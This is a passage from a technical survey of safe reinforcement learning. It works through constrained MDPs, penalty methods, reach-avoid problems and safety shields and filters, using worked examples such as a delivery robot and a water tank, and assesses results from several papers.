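A linear-programming solver also gives a shadow price for the risk limit, which is the rate at which the best reward rises as we relax the limit. For the robot, this rate is 2.7/0.03 = 90 for limits up to 0.03, then 2.3/0.17 ≈ 13.5 up to 0.2, and zero after that. Allowing another percentage point of risk therefore adds 0.9 to the best reward in the first range, but only about 0.14 in the second. These rates help in setting the limit. For example, lowering it from p = 0.1 to 0.03 would lose less than 1 unit of reward.

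The same two numbers appear if we drop the limit and instead subtract a penalty for each collision. The robot takes the short route when the penalty is below about 13.5, takes the detour and crosses when it is between 13.5 and 90, and stops in the aisle when it is above 90. Its risk jumps from 0.2 to 0.03 and then to 0, and no penalty forces it to choose a risk of 0.1. At exactly 230/17 (about 13.53), the short route, the detour with crossing, and all mixtures of the two are equally good, at about 9.29 after the penalty. These include the policy we want for p = 0.1, but also the short route, which has twice the permitted risk.

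Geibel and Wysotzki's search lowers the penalty step by step until the risk exceeds the limit. Here it would end with the robot taking the detour and crossing, which is safe but gives up about 0.95 of reward. A learner that raises the penalty when the risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below would keep switching between the two deterministic policies. Its average risk over training might be near 0.1 even if its final policy has a risk of 0.2.

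A penalty can still give the right value. For any penalty λ, the best reward after the penalty plus λp is at least the best reward achievable within the limit, and the two are equal when we choose λ to minimize that sum. At p = 0.1, the minimum is 9.29 + 13.53 × 0.1 = 10.65. The minimizing λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the risk limit, which is also the shadow price.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu state this equality as a theorem for a version with a separate multiplier for each state. Their proof moves the multipliers inside the sum over expected visits, which is valid only if the multiplier is the same in every state. This doesn't matter for a single limit at the start state, which has only one multiplier. They also suggest solving the multiplier problem as a linear program for deterministic policies. For the robot at p = 0.1, that program gives 10.65, but the best deterministic policy within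 the limit earns only 9.7. The program's value is an upper bound on what a deterministic policy can earn, and we may need randomisation to reach it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Sometimes we simply want the lowest possible risk, whatever it costs in reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask how large a penalty guarantees this. They define a safe policy as one with minimal risk from every state, which differs from meeting a risk limit, since minimal risk may still be high. Their answer is that the reward for entering an unsafe state should be lower than

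min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single move. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to reach an absorbing state, over all policies and starting states. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, we find the largest difference, across all states, between their chances of ending safely. C is the smallest of these values over all pairs.

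A riskier policy can gain at most D times the range of rewards, and from some state its risk is at least C higher than the minimum. A penalty above the range times D/C therefore always outweighs the gain from the added risk. This result assumes that rewards are not discounted, unsafe states end the run, and C is above zero.

The last condition is easy to break. The delivery robot can stop at once, or take the detour and stop if it ends up in the aisle. These two different policies both have zero risk in every state, so C is zero and the formula doesn't apply. If we remove the stop action at Start, C is 0.1 and D is 1.3. The rewards range from 0 to 15, so the formula gives −15 × 1.3/0.1 = −195.

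A penalty of 195 is enough, but we already know that any penalty above 90 makes this robot stop in the aisle. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that their bound is exact, so that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. The robot is a counterexample, because it follows the policy of minimal risk with a penalty of only 100. Even if we allow any task rewards between 0 and 15, a penalty above 135 is enough. The formula is better understood as giving a safe penalty than the smallest safe penalty.

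Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 on a small grid with a lava square. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, but large ones slowed learning, which is a reason not to choose an enormous penalty just to be sure. Since D and C are hard to calculate, their agent estimates a penalty while it learns. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has predicted for any state and uses the difference as the penalty, which in effect assumes that C is 1. When the researchers made the agent slip more often on the grid, it learned a larger penalty.

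They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. The method led to far fewer collisions than an ordinary learning algorithm or two algorithms designed for constrained problems, but the robot also collected less reward. The two constrained algorithms often led to collisions even with a cost limit of zero. Giving a learning algorithm a limit doesn't guarantee it will find a policy within that limit, whereas the linear program either finds one or shows that none exists.

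### p-safety and random stopping times

Control engineers often divide the states into a target set, a forbidden set and everything else. Wisniewski and Bujorianu call a process p-safe if the probability of reaching the forbidden set before the target set is at most p. The run ends when the process enters either set, which happens at a random stopping time. This definition matches our risk limit if we count Delivered and Halted as targets.

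But Wisniewski and Bujorianu impose the stricter condition that the limit must hold from every non-terminal state. At p = 0.015, the robot may then cross with a probability of only 0.15 once it is in the aisle. That leaves some risk unused at Start, so the best policy takes the short route about 5 per cent of the time. The expected reward is 7.65, compared with 8.35 when the limit applies only at Start. In return, the robot is never in a state where its remaining risk is above the limit. At p = 0.1, the two versions have the same solution because crossing has a risk of exactly 0.1.

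They also propose a test that needs only the possible moves out of each state. A policy passes if, in every state, the probability of moving straight into the forbidden set is at most q times the probability of moving straight into the target set. With q = p/(1 − p), every policy that passes is p-safe, and value iteration works again because each state has its own rule. But the test can also reject p-safe policies. Suppose a move has a 0.05 chance of a collision and otherwise leads to a place from which the robot always delivers safely. The policy's risk is 0.05, but it fails the test for every q because the move never leads straight to the target.

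All these calculations require known transition probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) uses linear programming for an agent that must learn them as it acts, and applies the limit only at the start state. The algorithm works in episodes and aims to keep the risk within p, with high confidence, both during and after learning. It encourages exploration by making optimistic assumptions about what the agent doesn't yet know. Optimism alone would lead to violations, so the method also needs a baseline policy that is safe from the start.

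Many methods assume that somebody supplies such a policy. Mazumdar and colleagues derive one from safe actions, which they define as actions that can't lead directly to a forbidden state. The agent needs this baseline only in the "proxy set", the states it must pass through before it can reach a forbidden one, and can explore at random elsewhere. In their simulations, an agent that knew the proxy set learned a better policy. Knowing the set wouldn't help the delivery robot, which can collide from both Start and Aisle, but it could help a robot that spends most of its time in empty corridors.

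They assume that the agent knows an upper bound on the number of steps in any run. This is stronger than assuming that every run ends eventually. A robot that stays at a busy crossing with probability 0.99 at each step will eventually leave, but there is no limit on how many steps that can take.

### When the agent can wait forever

A cautious agent may stay where it is indefinitely, in which case not every run ends. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) show in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* that policies that depend only on the current state can then do very badly in reach-avoid problems, where the agent maximises its probability of reaching a goal while keeping its risk within a limit.

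Their counterexample has a start state, a goal and a violation state. At the start, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try. Suppose the risk limit is 0.16, and trying leads to the goal with probability 0.08, to the violation state with probability 0.02, and otherwise back to the start. A memoryless policy that tries with any positive probability will keep trying until it reaches the goal or the violation state, so its risk is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, even if it tries only once in a thousand steps. The only memoryless policy within the limit always waits, so it never reaches the goal.

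An agent with a little memory can toss a biased coin once, at the start, so that with probability 0.8 it tries until the run ends and otherwise it waits forever. Its risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and its probability of reaching the goal is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The gap is larger if only one in a hundred completed attempts ends in a violation and the limit is 0.0099. The coin-tossing agent then reaches the goal with probability 0.98, while the best memoryless policy within the limit still never reaches it.

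We can avoid this difficulty by replacing waiting with a stop action that moves the agent to a halted state. Every run then ends, and the linear program over expected visits works. It gives eight expected tries and 0.2 expected stops, so the agent stops with probability 0.2/8.2, about 2.4 per cent, at each step. This policy reaches the goal with probability 0.64 and has a risk of 0.16. It is memoryless because the halted state itself records that the agent has given up.

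For models that contain endless waiting, Omidi and colleagues use a larger linear program, with two unknowns for each state and action. One, y, describes what the agent does before it settles down, and the other, z, is the long-run share of time it spends taking that action in that state. Ratios of the y values give one policy and ratios of the z values give another. The agent begins with the y policy and, at each step, switches permanently to the z policy with probability z(s)/(z(s) + y(s)), where y(s) and z(s) are the totals for its current state. It has to remember only whether it has switched. In the three-state example, the solution has y = 8 and z = 0.2 at the start state, so the probability of switching there is the same 2.4 per cent.

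In a test of the method, a simulated ship had to cross a windy river with an island in it. The ship could drop anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water. With a risk limit of 0.05, it reached port with probability 0.083 and anchored with probability 0.867. Raising the limit to 0.15 increased the probability of reaching port to 0.401 and reduced the probability of anchoring to 0.449. When the limit was loose enough to have no effect, the ship never anchored. It reached port with probability 0.669 and otherwise hit the island or crossed the river boundary.

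They compared the switching policy with a memoryless one constructed from the same solution, as in an earlier method by Ávila and Junca. At nine of twelve risk limits, the switching policy was more likely to reach port, by a relative margin of 0.27 to 15.96 per cent. At the limit with the widest gap, its probability of reaching port was 0.160, compared with 0.138 for the memoryless policy. These gaps are much smaller than the one in the counterexample. The comparison doesn't measure how well the best memoryless policy would do, because the one tested may not be the best.

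### Discounting reward but not risk

Memoryless policies can also fail when reward and risk have different discount factors. An operator may prefer a delivery today to one next week but consider a collision equally bad on either date. The reward then depends on discounted visits and the risk on undiscounted ones. We could write a flow equation for each, but both sets of visits must come from the same policy, so they must have the same ratios between actions in every state. That requirement multiplies unknowns together again, so the program is no longer linear.

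We can see what the best policy looks like by subtracting a penalty for risk from the reward. Suppose the penalty is 50 times the risk, rewards have a discount factor of 0.9, and a robot may reach the same aisle at different times. Crossing t steps after the start is worth 0.9ᵗ × 9 and carries a penalty of 50 × 0.1 = 5. After five steps, crossing is worth 5.31, so the robot should cross. After six, it is worth 4.78, so the robot should stop. The right action in the aisle depends on the time because discounting shrinks the reward but not the penalty.

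If runs have a maximum length, we can include the step number in the state. Each copy of a state then has its own discounted reward, and a single set of undiscounted visits is enough. The program grows by a factor of up to the number of steps. Our delivery robot doesn't need this because it can reach the aisle only after its first move, so we replace the 9 for crossing with 8.1.

Numbering the steps also lets us limit the probability of being in a region at each step. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe want such limits for groups of rescue vehicles that must not enter certain regions too often. Their method, also based on linear programming, looks for a policy that works from any initial state. It guarantees a minimum expected reward, which may be lower than the best possible.

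### Large and continuous models

The expected-visits program has one unknown for every state-action pair, and the number of pairs soon becomes too large. Omidi and colleagues also studied a pendulum that must stay nearly upright. Their model used a 201 by 201 grid for the pendulum's angle and speed and 81 levels of torque, giving about 3.3 million state-action pairs. They solved a related linear program for its minimal risk on a workstation with 32 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. Adding a third state variable at the same resolution would multiply the number of pairs by 201.

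A grid is also only an approximation. Omidi and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities for each pair from 100 random samples, and they note that their guarantees apply to the estimated model and don't automatically extend to the real pendulum. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 samples, so a risk limit of 0.001 would mean little in such a model.

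Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the grid. They maximise the probability of reaching a target within a fixed number of steps without leaving a safe set. The unknown is a function V giving this probability for every state. Working backwards from the last step, they look for the smallest V whose value at each state is at least the expected value after one more move, whatever control input the agent chooses. This is also a linear program, but it has infinitely many unknowns and constraints.

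The linear program becomes finite if V is a weighted sum of M bell-shaped curves, leaving only the M weights unknown, and the constraints are enforced only at N randomly chosen state-input pairs. If N ≥ (2/ε)(M + ln(1/β)), then with confidence 1 − β the solution violates at most a fraction ε of all the constraints. For M = 100, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this requires about 4,184 samples.

They tested the method on a simple moving system with five time steps. In the table, the number of dimensions includes the state and the control input, and the times are for one step's program. The error is the average difference between the predicted probability of success and the frequency of success in simulations.

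| Dimensions | Curves | Sampled constraints | Time to build and solve | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4,184 | 6 seconds | 0.07 |
| 6 | 500 | 20,184 | 135 seconds | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 970 seconds | 0.22 |

A grid with 201 points in each of eight dimensions would have more than 10¹⁸ points, so finishing all five steps in about 80 minutes is impressive. But an average error of 0.22 is far too large for enforcing a risk limit of 0.1. The approximation also tends to overestimate the probability of success, which could make a dangerous policy look safe. V would never be below the true probability if it satisfied every constraint, but because the constraints are only sampled, it can be too low in some places. Kariotoglou and colleagues therefore simulate the resulting policy to see how often it succeeds.

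Their objective also differs from a risk limit, because it counts a run as a failure whether the agent leaves the safe set or runs out of time. A delivery robot with this objective would have no reason to stop in the aisle, because stopping would certainly fail while crossing would succeed nine times out of ten.

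## A shield for a learning agent: the 2018 design

The linear program needs the transition probabilities before the agent takes its first step, but a learning agent usually doesn't know them. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns what actions do by trying them, including those that cause collisions if nothing blocks them, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that have led to more reward.

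A shield is a component that limits or replaces an agent's actions so that its behaviour meets a safety specification during and after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield in advance from a set of rules and a rough model of the environment. The model contains no rewards or probabilities. A conference version followed in 2018.

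### The water tank

The main example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Once a second, a controller decides whether the inlet valve should be open or closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and it flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The controller has to learn to keep the heater's energy use low without being told how that use depends on the water level.

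A safety automaton encodes the rules and works like the one for the delivery robot's horn. Its six ordinary states record whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. Breaking a rule leads to an error state.

The rough model is called an abstraction. It divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre each and, for each band, lists the bands the level can reach in the next second with the valve open or closed. It leaves out the heater because the heater doesn't affect safety. An abstraction must include every outcome that can happen, but it may also include some that never do.

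Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game between two players. Pairing six valve histories with 100 bands gives 600 states, and two more represent a broken rule and behaviour that the abstraction excludes, for a total of 602. The system player chooses the valve setting, and the environment player chooses any outcome the abstraction allows. The system player wins if no rule is ever broken.

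A state is winning if the system player can win from it whatever the environment player does. We can find the winning states by backward elimination. The shield then permits an action if all its possible outcomes are winning states.

Suppose the tank holds 3.5 litres and the valve has been open long enough that the controller may close it. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may flow out. That could leave 0.5 litres, below the 1-litre minimum in the automaton. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve, even though the tank would still hold at least 2.5 litres after one second. Similarly, once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add up to 6 litres. The maximum in the automaton is 99 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93.

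| Valve | Water level (litres) | Permitted settings |
|---|---|---|
| open for at least three seconds | below 4 | open |
| open for at least three seconds | 4 to 97 | open or closed |
| open for at least three seconds | above 97 | closed |
| closed for at least three seconds | below 2 | open |
| closed for at least three seconds | 2 to 93 | open or closed |
| closed for at least three seconds | above 93 | closed |
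| switched more recently | any winning state | current setting |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 4 and 93. Applying the same arithmetic to one more second at the current setting gives the limits of 2 and 97.

### Before the agent or after it

A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. The agent then learns as if it were in an MDP without the unsafe actions.

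A shield can be placed after the agent, where it checks each action the agent chooses. If the action is safe, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action. This works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one and substitutes its own only if all of them are unsafe. The 2018 version describes only this placement.

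*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a shield that lists allowed choices into one that replaces choices, and vice versa. The list contains the choices that the replacing shield would leave unchanged. The paper also covers agents that choose at random. Suppose the delivery robot wants to take the short route with probability 0.5, the detour with 0.3 and stop with 0.2. At a risk limit of zero, the paper's shield removes the short route and rescales the rest, so the robot takes the detour with probability 0.6 and stops with 0.4.

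When a shield replaces an action, the learner receives the replacement and its reward, and updates its estimate for the replacement as usual. The designer must also decide what the learner should record for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss giving that action either a penalty or the replacement's reward.

Suppose the delivery robot is in the aisle and proposes to cross, but the shield makes it stop. If the robot records a penalty of 1 for "cross", that action is worth −1 and "stop" is worth 0, so it learns to choose "stop" itself. If it instead records the reward for stopping as the reward for "cross", both actions are worth 0 and it may keep proposing to cross forever. That is harmless while the shield is on, but without the shield one crossing in ten would end in a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases, because even penalties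 don't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

The choice of replacement can also affect what the robot learns. If the shield replaces "short" with "detour" at Start and there is no penalty, proposing either route is worth 7. If it replaces "short" with "stop", proposing the short route is worth 0 and the robot learns to propose the detour.

Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield if the environment and the shield together behave like an ordinary MDP. The replacement rule must therefore stay the same over time, and the learner must be able to observe the shield's state. If the tank's controller could observe only the water level, "open" would sometimes open the valve and sometimes do nothing, depending on whether the valve had recently been switched.

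### When "stop" is the only permitted action

In the aisle, the shield's list contains only "stop", so the robot stops, receives a reward of 0 and the run ends. With a replacing shield, this happens whatever action the robot proposes. Either way, the robot never observes a crossing, so it can't learn how much reward crossing would bring or how dangerous it is. Unless there is a penalty, the robot can't tell from its experience whether it was forced to stop or robots simply can't cross aisles.

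The forced stop still affects what the robot learns to do earlier. Being in the aisle is now worth 0 instead of 9, so the detour is worth 7 instead of 9.7. Suppose a completely safe third route were worth 8. The robot would choose the detour over this route if it were free to cross the aisle, but would choose the third route if the shield would stop it there. The shield changes this decision without intervening in it, because both routes are on the shield's list.

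When the shield allows only one action, that action may be something other than a stop. If the tank's valve is closed and the level falls below 2 litres, the controller has to open it, and after every switch its next two decisions are forced. The list of allowed actions is never empty, because every winning state has at least one action that leads only to winning states.

### The experiments

The experiments in the 2018 version used small simulated tasks. The main learning algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. SARSA is a similar algorithm, and a deep Q-network uses a neural network to make the estimates.

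| Task | Learning algorithm | Episodes plotted | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Q-learning | 100 | under 2 seconds |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | Q-learning | 100 | under 2 seconds |
| driving round a block | deep Q-network | about 150 | 2 seconds |
| water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | 1,000 | under 1 second |
| 18 × 5 Pac-Man maze | approximate Q-learning | about 150 | under 7 seconds |

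In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without crashing. On the smaller grid, only the unshielded learners ever had negative rewards, and the shielded learner tended to learn faster. An unshielded learner with a large penalty for crashing never reached the maximum reward. The 2017 version of this task also had four bombs, and the robot wasn't allowed to stay on one for more than two consecutive steps.

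On the larger grid, Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners that proposed one action with learners that ranked three, with and without penalties for replaced actions. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Ranking can speed up learning because the learner gets several updates from one step. For example, if all three actions are unsafe, it updates its estimates for those three and for the action that replaces them.

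The car had to drive clockwise round a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. At each step it moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. Eight sensors detected walls less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Pac-Man maze, the agent had to visit every square without touching a ghost, and with a shield it succeeded from the first episode. All the water-tank learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took much less time.

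The 2017 version uses the video game Seaquest instead of Pac-Man. The learner controlled a submarine using only images of the screen. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but it wasn't allowed to surface while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield enforced both rules and made no difference to the learner's performance.

The shielded agents had no crashes in the grids, as expected, because Alshiekh and colleagues used an exact abstraction and the shield's construction rules crashes out. The experiments could still test whether a shielded agent learns well. It did, in most cases faster than an unshielded one, although the paper doesn't state how many training runs the reward curves represent.

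### Why the shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues define two desirable properties of a shield. A shield is safe if applying it makes every policy safe. It is maximally permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. At a risk limit of zero, the 2018 shield has both properties if its model is exact and the agent starts in a winning state.

Both properties follow from backward elimination. The permitted actions keep the agent in winning states, so it never reaches a violation state.

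No safe policy uses a blocked action in a state it can reach, because the action could lead to a state from which every policy risks a violation. This holds whatever the policy does in other states, so the shield can check each action without information about the rest of the policy. It would need that information if the risk limit were above zero.

Without an exact model, Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker result. For every action the shield blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. The real environment may be different. For example, if at most half a litre per second leaves the tank, closing the valve at 3.5 litres is safe, because at least 2 litres will remain after three seconds. The shield still forbids it because the abstraction allows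 an outflow of 1 litre per second.

The opposite error, in which the abstraction excludes something that can happen, is dangerous. Suppose somebody empties a bucket into the tank and the level rises by 10 litres in a second, which the abstraction excludes. The game then moves to the extra state for excluded behaviour, where the system player wins whatever happens next, so the shield permits every action from then on. The system player is responsible only for environments that match the abstraction, but a real tank would need some other protection.

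The guarantee also covers only the rules that somebody has written down, and it holds only while the shield's readings are correct. It doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so even an agent that never learns, or one that tries to cause a collision, stays safe. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for an approximate model the main drawback of their method, but they argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state.

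### Does filtering actions hinder learning?

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set out to refute many researchers' view that overriding an agent's actions makes learning harder and limits how good the agent can become. They describe two forms of this objection. One is that hard safety constraints interfere with learning and lower the agent's eventual performance. The other is that an agent with no information about the safety filter keeps attempting unsafe actions, so the filter keeps overriding it and the agent's behaviour oscillates.

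*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is common when actions are continuous quantities such as speed or torque. Suppose a robot may drive past a shelf at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter reduces proposed speeds of 2 and 3 metres per second to 1, so both earn the same reward and the learner can't tell that 2 is closer to the limit. The paper calls this action aliasing.

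The harm from aliasing depends on where the designer puts the filter. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment and estimate its effects from experience. Or the filter can be the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the shelf example, this change is zero, so the calculation gives the learner no signal to slow down. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

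A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the safe limit is 1 metre per second, a proposal of 3 is penalised twice as much as a proposal of 2, so the learner can tell which way to adjust. With remedies of this kind, putting the filter in the policy worked at least as well as putting it in the environment on a range of tasks. Penalties had made things worse on the 15 × 9 grid, where the robot had only four possible moves and a penalty couldn't reflect how far a proposal was from being safe.

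Aliasing affects how the agent learns a good policy, but it doesn't change how good the best policy is. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same for both placements. Oh and colleagues prove that this value equals that of the best policy that never causes a violation.

Their proof concerns a perfect filter φ, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action is safe if it can't take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. These are the winning states again, but without a finite abstraction. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter executes φ(s, a), so the best achievable value satisfies

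V(s) = max over proposed actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state after φ(s, a). As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as for an MDP in which we have deleted the unsafe actions. With a discount factor below 1, it has only one solution, so the two problems have the same best value. Likewise, a policy that comes within ε of the best value in the filtered environment also comes within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on.

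For the delivery robot, this best value is 7, compared with the 12 it could earn by taking the short route. By the theorem, learning behind a filter does not lower the best value any further than the ban on violations already does. In a finite MDP with an exact model, this also follows from the 2018 shield's permissiveness, since a shield that leaves every safe policy unchanged also leaves the best one unchanged. Oh and colleagues extend the result to continuous states and actions.

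The proof has several conditions:

- Every training run starts in a state from which the agent can remain safe forever.
- Transition probabilities, rewards and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect. If it also blocked the detour, the delivery robot would still be safe, but its best value would fall from 7 to 0.
- The learning algorithm converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards.

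The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* adds that any further requirements of the algorithm, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, must also hold with the filter on. An algorithm with no convergence guarantee doesn't gain one from the filter. The theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, so it doesn't refute the objection that filtering can slow learning. Oh and colleagues leave the question of learning time to future work.

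They tested two filters on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast round a circle inside a square wall. The first filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy. It allowed the action only if the car could come to a near standstill without a violation. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The second filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. It let some violations through, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods, an ordinary learner and an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

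Both filtered learners eventually earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, although neither filter is known to be perfect. For instance, the simulating filter rejects a safe action if its backup policy can't stop the car in time. The experiments therefore show that imperfect filters can also work well, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter earned more reward than all the others and learned considerably faster. A filter can't create better policies, so the others must have missed good policies available to them. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped because driving fast near the wall leads to many crashes, and the filtered learner lost no time to them. On the goal task, where the car could often reach the goal without going near an obstacle, the filter affected learning speed less.

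## Shields that tolerate some risk, and why none is both safe and fully permissive

A shield that allows no risk may block almost everything the agent wants to do. In one test by Heck and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid of 15 squares, with a pit and some slippery squares, and a zero-risk shield left only 2 per cent of the agent's choices unchanged. In other problems, no policy has zero risk, so no shield can enforce that limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) give both reasons for designing a shield that tolerates some risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*.

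### Comparing each action with the safest one

For each action, Jansen and colleagues compute the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Call this R(s, a). The lowest value among the actions in a state is the state's minimal risk, R(s). The shield allows an action if

δ · R(s, a) ≤ R(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the minimal risk, and at δ = 0 it allows everything.

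In the delivery robot example without stop actions, the short route has a risk of 0.2, and the detour followed by crossing has a risk of 0.03. The shield therefore allows the short route only if δ is at most 0.03/0.2 = 0.15.

The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. A fixed limit on risk could block every action in states where all of them are dangerous. But the test allows the most risk in the most dangerous states. With δ = 0.5, an action with a risk of 0.8 passes if the minimal risk is 0.4, while an action with a risk of three in a million fails if the minimal risk is one in a million.

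Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man with one to four ghosts. The shield needs a model with probabilities, so they estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. They left out which dots Pac-Man had yet to collect, since these affect only the score, and this cut the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They computed the risk over only the next ten steps, because errors in an estimated model build up over time and because the long-run probability of a violation is often 1, in which case the rule can't be used to separate good actions from bad ones.

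The table gives averages over 300 training episodes. A win means collecting all the dots.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player rarely or never won. Ten steps of lookahead weren't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

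In a second test, a fork-lift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The fork-lift completed its task in 16 per cent of episodes with no shield, 31 per cent with two shielded crossings and 71 per cent with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

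These are large improvements over a weak baseline, a simple learner that sees only a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. The tests also don't show whether the shield keeps the risk within a given limit, because it had no limit to meet and lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress.

### Working out the risk during the run

Computing the risk of every action in every state in advance soon takes too much computation. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute it while the agent is running. For example, a robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until the next junction, so the shield uses that time to compute the risk of each possible turn over the next k steps, allowing for everything that other agents might do before the robot gets there. It then blocks the turns whose risk is too far above the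 minimum.

The calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the robot may reach the junction before the shield has finished, and the method works only where the robot can safely wait. A short horizon is also dangerous. The shield checks only k steps ahead, so it can let the agent into a position where every action is likely to lead to a violation, as long as the violation would come more than k steps later. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

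They also tested whether an agent that learns behind a shield can later do without it. They trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake, with and without a shield. The shielded agents always performed better during training, but without the shield, most of their policies were less safe than those of agents that had never had one. This happened even when the agents received a penalty for every blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues had warned that penalties don't guarantee a safe final policy, and these results support their advice to leave the shield on.

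### What the threshold rules get wrong

The relative rule allows no risk when the agent can always stop without harm. The minimal risk is then zero in every state except the violation states, so for any δ above zero, δ · R(s, a) ≤ 0 holds only if R(s, a) is also zero. The shield therefore blocks every risky action, just as a zero-risk shield does. For the delivery robot with its stop actions, it blocks "short" and "cross" and leaves an expected reward of 7, whether δ is 0.5 or 0.001. Heck and colleagues found the same in all their test problems, each of which had a policy with zero risk.

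When the minimal risk is positive, δ has no fixed relation to the risk limit p. If the minimal risk is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.2, which exceeds a limit of 0.1 in a single step. Heck and colleagues prove that for any δ and p strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has this problem. In another MDP, the same shield blocks an action even though no policy could exceed the limit.

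The obvious repair is to add instead of multiply. An action passes if its risk is at most ε above the minimum:

R(s, a) ≤ R(s) + ε.

Jansen and colleagues describe their shield this way in their introduction but formally define it by the relative rule. With ε = 0.1, the additive rule works well for the delivery robot. It blocks the short route and allows crossing, so the robot can earn 9.7 at a risk of 0.03.

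But the shield grants this allowance again at every step. Suppose the robot has to cross ten aisles, each with a collision risk of 0.1, and can stop harmlessly before each one. The minimal risk before each crossing is zero, so the shield allows all ten. The total risk of the trip is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. To keep the total risk of ten such steps within 0.1, we would have to reduce ε to about 0.0105. The shield would then block every crossing in this example, even if the robot were going to cross just one aisle and stop.

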